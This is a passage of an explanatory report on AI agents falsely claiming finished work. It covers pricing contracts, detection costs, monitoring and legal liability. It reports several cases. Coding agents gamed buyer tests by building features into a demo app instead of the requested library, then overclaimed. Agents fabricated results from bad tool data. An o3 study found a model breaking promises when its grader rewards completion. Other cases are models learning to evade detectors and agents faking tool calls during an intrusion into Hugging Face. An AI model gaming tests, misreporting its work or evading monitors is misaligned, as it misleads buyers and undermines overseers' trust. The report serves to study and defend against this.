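The team then calculated weekly accounts under two payment rules. Under token billing, the firm pays the provider for tokens and the employee a salary. The team calls the other rule OutcomeShare. In the version shown in the table, the provider gets 10% of the value of correct work, and the employee gets 40% plus a salary. Employees pay a fine when an audit finds faults in their work. Because audits miss some faults, the fine is set high enough to equal the damage on average.

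The accounts assume that employees can inspect the work with 80% accuracy. Under OutcomeShare, employees deliver a piece of work only if the expected bonus is at least as large as the expected fine.

| Per week | Token-max, token billing | Outcome-max, token billing | Outcome-max, OutcomeShare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit | −$5,429 | −$14,746 | $275 |
| Employee's income | $2,400 | $2,400 | $3,443 |
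| Provider's revenue | $2 | $3 | $535 |
| Correct deliveries | 9.8 | 38.3 | 19.4 |
| Faulty deliveries | 15.6 | 61.3 | 2.9 |

The firm loses most with outcome-max employees and token billing, even though its agents work more efficiently. About 39% of deliveries are correct under either style, but outcome-max employees get through roughly four times as many tasks. They deliver everything, and each faulty delivery costs the firm as much as a correct one is worth. OutcomeShare avoids most of these losses because employees hold back work they doubt, though they also hold back about half of the correct work.

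A firm can pay its provider by result and still leave its own staff with the cost of false reports. In this design, the provider bears little of the cost of faulty work because it loses only its fee, while the employee who approved the work pays the fine. Xu and colleagues also tested a rule under which employees delivered anything that was at least as likely to be right as wrong. The firm made $2,865 a week and the provider took in $1,504, but fines reduced the employee's income to $150.

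In a separate calculation, Xu and colleagues changed only the provider's fee, keeping the outcome-max work the same and leaving out damage from faulty deliveries. Switching from token billing to a fee of 20% of the value of correct work raised the provider's weekly revenue from about $3 to $703 and cut the firm's profit by the same $700, because the new fee was far more than the tokens had cost.

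These amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. The table values the work at $240 for each hour of labour it replaces, and the firm breaks even at about $215. At $240, the 95% interval for the firm's profit still runs from a loss of $1,176 to a gain of $2,161. The provider's figures are revenue before computing costs, so they don't show whether it makes a profit.

The simulation also didn't test whether payment changes behaviour, since no money changed hands and the prompts told employees how to act. When the prompts stated the goal but not how to pursue it, success rates were identical and token use differed by only about 4%. In another test, a prompt that warned of a large fine and told employees to verify the work cut faulty deliveries from 15.5% to 2.9% of tasks. The share of work that employees accepted also fell, from 52.0% to 15.3%. Because the prompt combined the warning with the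 instruction to verify, the test can't show what a fine alone would do.

### Paying on noisy results

Economists call a rule that ties payment to performance a contract, and they have studied contracts in which the buyer measures performance imperfectly. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain that evaluations of AI work are often noisy and expensive. A more accurate evaluation gives the seller better incentives, but the buyer has to pay for it.

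A buyer can save money by running a cheap check first and an expensive one only when it is likely to help. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which the seller secretly chose one of three models, and the buyer wanted GPT-4o, the best of them. The buyer could see the length of each answer for free. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further. If the answer was short, the buyer had a more expensive model compare it with a reference answer, and paid $0.47 if it did well. This left the buyer 14% better off than paying on length alone.

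The models are old, and the exact rule wouldn't work for agents' reports. A seller could collect the $0.03 by padding its answers, just as an agent can write a long, confident report about work it skipped. The first check has to use something hard to fake, such as a log of the files the agent opened.

Paying per success can also reward providers for using less reliable models. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client who stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. The provider receives one payment however many attempts that takes, so it may prefer a cheaper model that fails more often. On a small software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% for less than a third of the cost. If attempts succeed independently at these rates, the provider spends about 64% less per success with the older model.

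The client bears the cost of checking each attempt, which the provider doesn't see. The older model takes an average of 2 attempts to succeed, compared with 1.64 for the newer one. If each check costs the client $30, a provider that saves money by using the older model adds about $11 to the client's cost per success.

Paying only when every task succeeds doesn't solve the problem. A client who leaves after the first failure would then never pay, and a provider that expected this would have no reason to use the better model.

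Velasevic and colleagues propose a payment based on the whole record of results when the client leaves. The contract compares how likely that record would be with each model:

M = chance of this record with the cheaper model ÷ chance of this record with the promised model

The provider receives a fixed payment if M is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. With the success rates above, each success multiplies M by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. After ten tasks, the provider gets paid if six succeeded, because M is about 0.82, but not if only five did, because M is then about 1.28.

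Ten results are too few to separate the models reliably. A provider that used the better model throughout would receive the payment about 66% of the time, only 28 percentage points more often than one that used the cheaper model. If the better model costs $10 more to run over the ten tasks, the payment has to be at least $36 for the better model to be more profitable. The payment must be larger if the client might leave at any point.

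A more lenient threshold protects honest providers from bad luck but requires a larger payment. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that the client has enough bargaining power to set these terms, but most small buyers lack that power.

Their contract deals with the secret use of a cheaper model, not with false reports, and it works only if results are reported accurately. Suppose the cheaper model reported half its failures as successes and nobody noticed. It would appear to succeed 75% of the time, more often than the better model actually succeeded, and the buyer would usually pay.

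### Passing the test without doing the work

An agent's own tests are a poor basis for payment, although software tests in general seem suited to it because they run automatically and don't depend on customers' silence. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features to programs in stages and then ran hidden tests. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages.

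If a vendor charged $20 for each stage that passed its agent's own tests, a buyer would pay about $1,476 for 100 stages, including about $698 for work that failed the hidden tests. The vendor would also miss out on about $237 for correct work that failed the agent's own tests.

Tests supplied by the buyer are better, but an agent can satisfy them without delivering what the buyer asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of components that other programs can reuse. One version ran Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as sorting and selecting rows.

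A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the tests ran on a small demonstration app. In six of the 18 runs, agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, and the one in which the agent never ran the tests passed 161.

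In seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one of the table's main functions directly into the demonstration app, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one such run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a run with a working library, 12 of the 29 failed.

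Some of these agents also overclaimed. One reported that it had built a component library with sorting, selection and resizing, and gave its test result as "222 passed". The researchers scored that run at 221, so the test claim was nearly right, but there was no library because the agent had put everything in a single 1,758-line file. The instructions asked for reusable components in every run, and in half the runs with test access, the instructions also described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.

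Under a contract that required at least 221 passes, the buyer would have paid for all 11 of these runs, including the seven with missing or unused parts, and for none of the six unfinished but genuine libraries. The buyer would discover the problem only when another program tried to use the library. The 18 runs all covered one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Four of the 11 libraries were sound, so access to tests doesn't always cause it.

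A buyer could reduce the risk by withholding some tests until delivery and running them from a separate program that has to use the library. This makes the result harder to fake, but somebody has to pay for the extra tests.

### The sellers' case

Sellers can reasonably object to bearing risks that the buyer controls. The buyer writes the instructions, supplies the data and decides which systems the agent can use. Salesforce called messy data "the single biggest reason agents fail" when it announced its new pricing. Its product is meant to address this, but no vendor can make an agent give correct answers from a returns policy that the buyer forgot to update.

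Suppose each attempt costs the seller $5 and its agent completes 80% of tasks. The seller must charge $6.25 per completed task to break even. If one buyer's vague instructions reduce the completion rate on their tasks to 50%, each task completed for that buyer costs the seller $10, a loss of $3.75. If the seller then raises the fee for everyone, buyers with clear instructions pay for the others' failures. Those with clear instructions may switch to metered pricing, which would leave the seller with the customers whose tasks fail most often.

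Under outcome-based pricing, buyers still pay the average cost of failure, because a seller that stays in business has to recover the cost of all its $5 attempts from the tasks that succeed. But the price is more predictable for the buyer, and the seller has a reason to complete more tasks.

Buyers can also abuse a system of paying only for results. A buyer who alone decides whether work is complete can avoid a $20 fee by rejecting a finished task. Fixed rules set by the seller prevent that, which is part of Salesforce's argument for them, but they let the seller decide what counts as complete. A record that neither side can easily alter, such as a bank's confirmation of a refund, is fairer to both.

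Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that payment should compensate the seller for the risk that good work fails for outside reasons, such as a recession that hurts a good marketing campaign. The seller can also charge for a step it largely controls. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies a sales lead and sends it to the next step, whether or not the lead later buys anything. Amazon's guidance, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, suggests separate payments for each successful candidate an agent screens and each successful hire. The first payment limits the seller's risk, and the second gives the seller a reason to care about the final result.

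### Which tasks suit payment by result?

Paying only for results works best when someone can easily check the result without relying on the agent's report, and when the result is hard to produce without doing the work. The seller also needs enough control over the outcome to accept the risk at a reasonable price.

| Task | Possible basis for payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | The payment system shows the right amount going to the right customer | Doesn't show that the customer was entitled to it |
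| Update a pull request | The project's page shows the intended version | Doesn't show that the code is good |
| Build a reusable library | Tests held back until delivery, run from a separate program | Expensive to write, and may miss faults |
| Answer a customer's question | The customer confirms, or doesn't return | The customer may believe a wrong answer |
| Audit a system's security | No cheap and reliable measure | Missed flaws look the same as a clean result |

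Handling refunds suits payment by result best, because the record that proves the result already exists. Answering a customer's question can suit it too, if a wrong answer does little harm. But if the customer will rely on the answer to make an expensive decision, returning a $2 fee for a wrong answer leaves nearly all of the loss with the buyer or the customer.

Paying only for results works poorly for audits, however the buyer defines the result. Paying for each flaw found rewards trivial or invented findings, as happened with curl's bug bounty, and paying for a clean result rewards checking less. It may be better to pay for the audit itself and require a record of which files the agent read.

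## Who can catch a false report most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the harm to whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the least-cost avoider, whether or not that party was at fault. That party will then prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

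The best precaution has the lowest sum of its own cost and the expected harm it leaves. A $10 check that leaves $5 of expected harm is therefore better than a $2 check that leaves $30. No single party is the least-cost avoider for every false report, because each can see and change different things.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training runs, test results and traffic to its models | What training rewards |
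| Agent vendor | The transcript | The agent's instructions and tools, and any checks before a report goes out |
| Deploying firm | Its own databases, servers and records | What agents may access, and how its systems signal errors |
| User | The result, and what they wanted | The request, and whether to accept the work |

### What training rewards

Providers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the results. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which can include making false claims if the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report.

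Suppose a run that the grader accepts as complete earns 1, a false claim that it catches earns 0, and an honest admission of failure earns 0.2. If the grader catches 60% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.4 on average, twice as much as an admission. For an admission to earn more than a false claim, the provider has to raise the credit for admissions above 0.4 or catch more than 80% of false claims.

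Smyth and colleagues suggest that the problem gets worse as tasks get harder, because the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it still takes little. A grader may also give a whole run a single score, which rewards a false sentence along with the good work around it. They note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

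Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training can make a model put its grader's preferences above honesty. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

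| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what the documents said about the grader. Breaking a promise differs from filing a false status report, and the team tested o3, an old model, without its safety training. But the experiment does show that a model can behave honestly because it expects honesty to score well, and such a model may stop being honest if its expectations change.

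Yang and colleagues warn that if a provider's grader rewards only the absence of false claims, models may learn to leave things out. They suggest testing a grader on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should score well for reporting. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. In one case they cite, a model trained to predict the results of an agent's tool calls learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores without making it more accurate.

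### What system cards measure

Providers publish some of their own tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 3.7% and Claude Fable 5 4.6%. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled users in 75.5% of its incomplete reviews. The most likely reason is that a failing test leaves an error message in the transcript and an unopened file doesn't. A model can get much better at admitting failures it has run into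 without getting better at noticing what it skipped.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That category includes much more than false reports, so overclaiming may have fallen by a different proportion. Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A monitor that compares claims with tool results depends less on that reasoning.

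A vendor's instructions can also affect a model's honesty. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. A provider's test results may therefore not hold for a product that gives the model different instructions.

### Comparing a report with the transcript

The vendor has the transcript, so it can check a report before the user sees it. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, does this in four steps:

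1. It takes the complete report and the relevant part of the transcript before it. It sees nothing that the user said or discovered afterwards.
2. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the records, using the team's categories of false claim as a guide. For a claim of success, for example, it looks at how much of the task the agent covered.
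4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector found that the saved code used a "Load more" button instead. The same model missed the difference when given a plain prompt to find any unfaithful claims.

The team tested both methods on the 2,356 claims its human readers could settle. FaithDetector found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The plain prompt found 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. All the reports came from public projects, so either method may do worse in a company's private systems.

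Some false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. The human readers accepted this, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file was there.

Yang and colleagues give no running cost, but list prices allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token transcript once and writing 5,000 tokens of findings would cost $1. A detector that rereads parts of the transcript would cost more, so $2 per report is a reasonable working figure.

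With that figure, both methods can be added to the earlier cost example, in which an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 16 of the other 20 as done. Suppose each report contains about six claims, as in the test, and each false "done" report contains one false claim that matters. If false alarms are independent, FaithDetector would flag about 12% of accurate reports and the plain prompt about 22%. Assume also that a person checks each flagged report for $30 and always reaches the right answer.

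| Who checks the "done" reports | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $82.40 |
| A person checks every report | $47.84 |
| The plain prompt, then a person checks flagged reports | $50.37 |
| FaithDetector, then a person checks flagged reports | $30.20 |

With these inputs, the plain prompt is slightly worse than having a person check everything, because it lets too many false reports through. FaithDetector cuts the cost by more than a third.

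A customer with access to the transcript could also check the agent's report against it, but every customer would have to set up that check separately. The vendor needs to build it only once and can send a flagged report back to the agent before anyone relies on it. The vendor is therefore the least-cost avoider for claims that the transcript contradicts, such as when an agent reports running a test it never ran.

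The vendor may still have little reason to check its agent's reports. In the example, a vendor that ran FaithDetector would spend $1.92 per task and save its customers $19.56 compared with checking every report themselves. If it charged $20 for every "done" report, it would also lose about $2.78 per task in fees for the false reports it caught. It gains only if customers notice the improvement and pay more or stay longer.

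The transcript also has to be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The vendor therefore needs to record tool calls with software that the agent can't alter.

### When a tool gives the agent bad data

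A report can match the transcript and still be wrong if a tool returned incomplete data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and deliberately caused nine kinds of tool fault, such as denied access, timeouts and missing data. The agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

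Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the correct answer 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17.3% of the time. Kaynar and colleagues call the last group fabrications, though many were honest calculations from bad data. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 instead of $48,750.

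Incomplete data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. Agents rarely questioned data that looked plausible. In 91% of runs where a tool returned incomplete or corrupted data, they repeated the request at most once.

The team then added a monitor that used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each later step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool result and recalculated totals where it could. The monitoring model then checked only whether the answer addressed the right question. If the answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

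An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. A model asked for a general opinion can't verify a total, but code can recalculate it.

| | No monitor | Code-only final check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Admitted failure or gave no result | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

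Correct answers increased most for the two Llama models, which date from 2024. DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 67.6% to 73.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.7 percentage points as its fabrications fell by 6.9 points. A vendor with a strong agent will therefore probably see a smaller benefit than the averages suggest.

The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and the agent took 11 steps. If a call cost as much as a step, the monitor would add 58% to the computing cost. If a call cost twice as much as a step, the monitor would cost more than the agent. Kaynar and colleagues give no dollar figure, but the average call in the TraceLab data cost about 11 cents. At that price, the monitor would cost about $0.73 per run, or $11 for each fabrication it prevented. It would also increase the number of correct answers. Every run in the calculation contained a planned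 fault. A run without errors would cost much less to monitor, because the step-by-step review begins only after an error.

The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. No error had appeared in 224 of 324 such runs, so the monitor never intervened in them. The code couldn't catch the wrong totals either, since they matched the rows the agent had received.

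The deploying firm is better placed to prevent these reports because it controls the systems that supply the data. It can make a database return an error instead of half a table, or include the expected number of rows with each result. When Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the failing tool returned, fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and in 16.0% with an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. A firm can also set its release system to block a fix from being marked as live until the version on the server matches the version the agent sent.

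The firm also decides how much access to give agents. When agents could change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on tasks with denied access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Few firms would want agents to override their access controls just to finish more tasks, and only the firm can judge which controls matter.

### What the user can check

The user may be the only one who knows what they wanted. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user asked for a model's error message to appear on a particular card on the screen. The agent instead changed a list on the settings page, but reported that the message would appear on the card. A careful reader could have found the mistake in the code, but the user only had to open the page. If the request had been vague, a detector might have found nothing wrong.

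Users benefit most from checking the end state, whether that is a card on the screen, a pull request's page or a customer's bank record.

Users could check more if reports included their evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should include the exact version it applies to, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The agent that tested a plugin's start-up against a stand-in could have reported that this test passed and that start-up in the real program still needed checking. The user would then have known what to try next. The same format would help an agent that resumes the job later by separating finished work from pending checks.

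The proposal is untested, and evidence helps only if the reader looks at it and understands it. Evidence helps most when software copies it directly from the tool records, because an agent that writes a false claim could also write false evidence for it. The vendor would have to build this feature, which would save the user time.

Asking the agent "Are you sure?" takes little effort but is unreliable. Kaynar and colleagues cite research finding that models often make their answers worse when they try to correct them without outside evidence. It is better to ask for something the user can verify, such as which version the pull request now contains.

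In the fault study, a standing instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and barely changed the rate of correct answers. Adding it takes almost no effort, so users and vendors have little reason to leave it out. It didn't help with incomplete data, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

The delegation runs in OverclaimBench showed that adding subagents is a poor substitute for checking. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Like a human user, the main agent can end up relying on a report about work it didn't see.

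### Who pays for the checking?

Providers should reduce agents' general tendency to overclaim, because one change to training reaches every vendor and customer. In the cost example, cutting the share of failures that an agent reports as done from 80% to 10% saves $27.04 per task if users know about the improvement. That is worth $27,040 a year to a firm with 1,000 annual tasks and about $27 million across a million tasks, so a provider could justify a large research project that no single customer could.

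The provider pays first for both that research and monitoring, and may recover the money through its prices. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools and says this has a "significant compute cost". The monitoring targets misaligned behaviour in general, so customers can't assume it will catch an ordinary false claim that a task is done.

The vendor pays for transcript checks under a subscription, while the customer is likely to pay under metered pricing. The deploying firm pays its engineers to make system failures visible and to build checks into releases. The user spends time comparing the result with what they asked for, and that time is rarely billed to anyone.

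Users and reviewers do much of the checking, even when the vendor could do it for less. If someone spends $30 discovering that an agent never ran its tests, the vendor could often have found this out for $2 by comparing the report with the transcript. Having the vendor check would lower the total cost, even if it passed the full $2 on to its customers. Users would still need to look at the result, because a report can match all the vendor's records and still describe something the user never wanted.

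## Who is legally liable when someone relies on a false report?

Someone who wants compensation for relying on a false report needs a legal claim against a particular defendant, and each kind of claim has its own requirements. The law doesn't automatically hold liable whoever could most easily have caught the false report. Contract law offers the best chance of recovering compensation for wasted hours, but usually only from the other party to the contract.

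Courts have said very little about agents' status reports. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, June 2026) called this question "wide open." The closest decisions concern a chatbot that misstated a refund policy and search summaries that contained false accusations.

### Breach of contract or warranty

To claim for breach of contract, a claimant has to show that the other party made a promise, broke it and so caused a loss. A warranty is one such promise, about the quality of what the seller supplies. A vendor that promised a result and didn't deliver it can be liable even if nobody meant to deceive the buyer.

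The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group, published a non-binding statement on AI and English law in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the UKJT's conclusion that a contract about AI "poses no special difficulty".

It is harder to determine what the vendor promised. A vendor that sells access to an agent hasn't necessarily promised that every task will succeed. In England, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a promise of reasonable care and skill to business contracts for services, but a task can fail even when the vendor keeps that promise. A false report of completion is most clearly a breach if the contract promises accurate reports or ties the fee to a defined result. If the contract counts a customer's silence as a result, the vendor may be able to keep its fee without breaking any promise.

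Damages aim to put the claimant where they would have been if the other party had kept its promise. In the earlier cost example, a user who accepts a false report loses $500, while a user who knows the work is incomplete pays $60 to repair it. If the vendor promised finished work, the user's loss is $500. If it promised only truthful reports, the loss is $440, because the user would still have paid $60 for the repair.

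The loss also has to be foreseeable. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft for replacement. The mill's owners couldn't recover their lost profits because, in the court's view, the carrier had no reason to expect the mill to stand idle. A buyer who tells the vendor that a payments system depends on the agent's work therefore has a stronger claim than one who doesn't.

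In the example, most of the cost of overclaiming came from checking reports that turned out to be true. A vendor doesn't break a promise by delivering a true report, so even a user who wins a legal claim over a false report can't recover that money unless the contract guaranteed a certain level of accuracy.

### Why wasted hours are hard to recover without a contract

Lawyers call a financial loss "pure economic loss" when it doesn't follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to their property. An afternoon spent redoing an agent's work is one example. When the claim isn't based on a contract, courts often refuse to compensate such losses, even if the defendant was careless.

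In the New York case *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent company, and a lender relied on it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An agent's false report could also cause losses for many people. If a firm believes an agent's report that a fix to its payments service is "deployed and healthy" and the service fails, thousands of shops could lose sales, and their suppliers could lose orders.

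Courts also reason that businesses can protect themselves against financial loss by contract. The rule can still seem harsh. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers when a leak drove residents from their homes. California's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover their losses by suing for negligence, because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

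The main exception is for someone who takes responsibility for the accuracy of what they tell another person. English courts trace it to *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), which concerned a bank's misleading credit reference. The bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that a claim for pure economic loss over AI generally needs a "special relationship" of this kind. A vendor that tells a firm it can act on the agent's reports is closer to having such a relationship than a model provider that has never dealt with the firm.

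*Ultramares* also left open a claim for fraud. The accountants had certified, as a matter of their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. Cardozo held that a jury could find fraud if the accountants had claimed knowledge they didn't have. An agent does something very similar when it claims to have read a file it never opened. But fraud requires a dishonest or reckless person, and usually nobody at the vendor knows about the particular report.

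A company can claim for staff time more easily when the loss follows from property damage. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), a flood damaged a publisher's archive. England's Court of Appeal held that a company claiming for staff time must prove how much time was diverted and that the diversion significantly disrupted its business. Most firms don't record how long employees spend arguing with an agent, so they may struggle to prove such a claim.

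### Negligent misrepresentation

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied on time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

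To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to establish five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Moffatt succeeded on all five. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the flights would have cost at the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

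The *Moffatt* decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether those terms protected the airline. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

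The chatbot had also misstated a policy, whereas an overclaim misstates what an agent did. Suppose a firm's agent falsely tells a customer that it has issued a refund. The firm probably owes the customer a duty of care, and its payment records show that the report was false. The customer can't see those records, so relying on the report seems reasonable. Negligence is less certain, because the firm could present evidence that it tested and monitored the agent carefully.

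The loss from the false report may also be small. The firm owed the refund before the agent said anything, so the customer can claim that money anyway. The report causes only the extra loss, such as an overdraft fee the customer is charged while waiting.

### Should the user have checked?

A developer who relies on a coding agent may find it harder to win a claim than Moffatt did. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* lists factors that could affect liability for a chatbot's statement in England, including whether the chatbot was well known to "hallucinate", or make things up. The developer could therefore cite published rates of overclaiming to argue that the vendor knew of the problem and should have done more, but the vendor could cite the same rates to argue that the developer should have been more careful.

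If the user was also at fault, a court can reduce the damages. A user who lost $440 and was 25% to blame would receive $330. The UKJT gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and avoidable. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, say it is important whether the user was acting commercially and how far they verified the output.

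In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution by comparing its cost with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The earlier test for whether to check a report has the same form. In the cost example, a user who knew that the agent often overclaimed was careless not to check its reports, but a user of the more honest agent could reasonably accept its reports unchecked. The user of the more honest agent would therefore have a better claim if a false report got through.

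The same test counts against the vendor of the agent that often overclaims, because checking transcripts would cost much less than the losses it would prevent. But even a careless vendor isn't liable in negligence for pure economic loss unless it owed the user a duty to prevent that loss.

### Responsibility for one's own system

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

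An employer has "vicarious liability" for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If an employee carelessly tells a customer that a refund has gone through, the employer is liable. The UKJT concluded that this rule can't apply to an AI agent, because the agent isn't a legal person and can't itself be liable. A customer misled by an AI agent therefore has to show that the firm was careless or that the statement was legally the firm's own.

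According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, a firm may be liable for a chatbot's statement if the firm adopted or authorised the statement or held it out as its own. An organisation with a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if using AI was reasonable.

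The Regional Court of Munich took a similar view to the Canadian tribunal on June 9, 2026. Google's AI summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made the connection. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held Google liable. The court also rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", according to Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*.

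The ruling has limited relevance to status reports because the publishers sued over what Google told other people about them. The publishers hadn't relied on the summaries and, unlike a firm that accepts an agent's work, had no chance to check them first.

Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a shop can't escape liability by arguing that its agent "decided" not to issue a refund. The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

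The law firm Baker Botts describes AB 316's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The claimant still has to prove a case, for example by showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. The defendant can still argue that the loss was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. AB 316 covers the model provider, the agent vendor and the deploying firm, but it doesn't settle how they should divide the loss. It also doesn't change California's rule on pure economic loss.

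Model providers are the hardest to hold liable in England too. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UKJT's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Overclaiming is foreseeable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both measure it, but a claimant who has lost only money would still need to show a special relationship with the provider.

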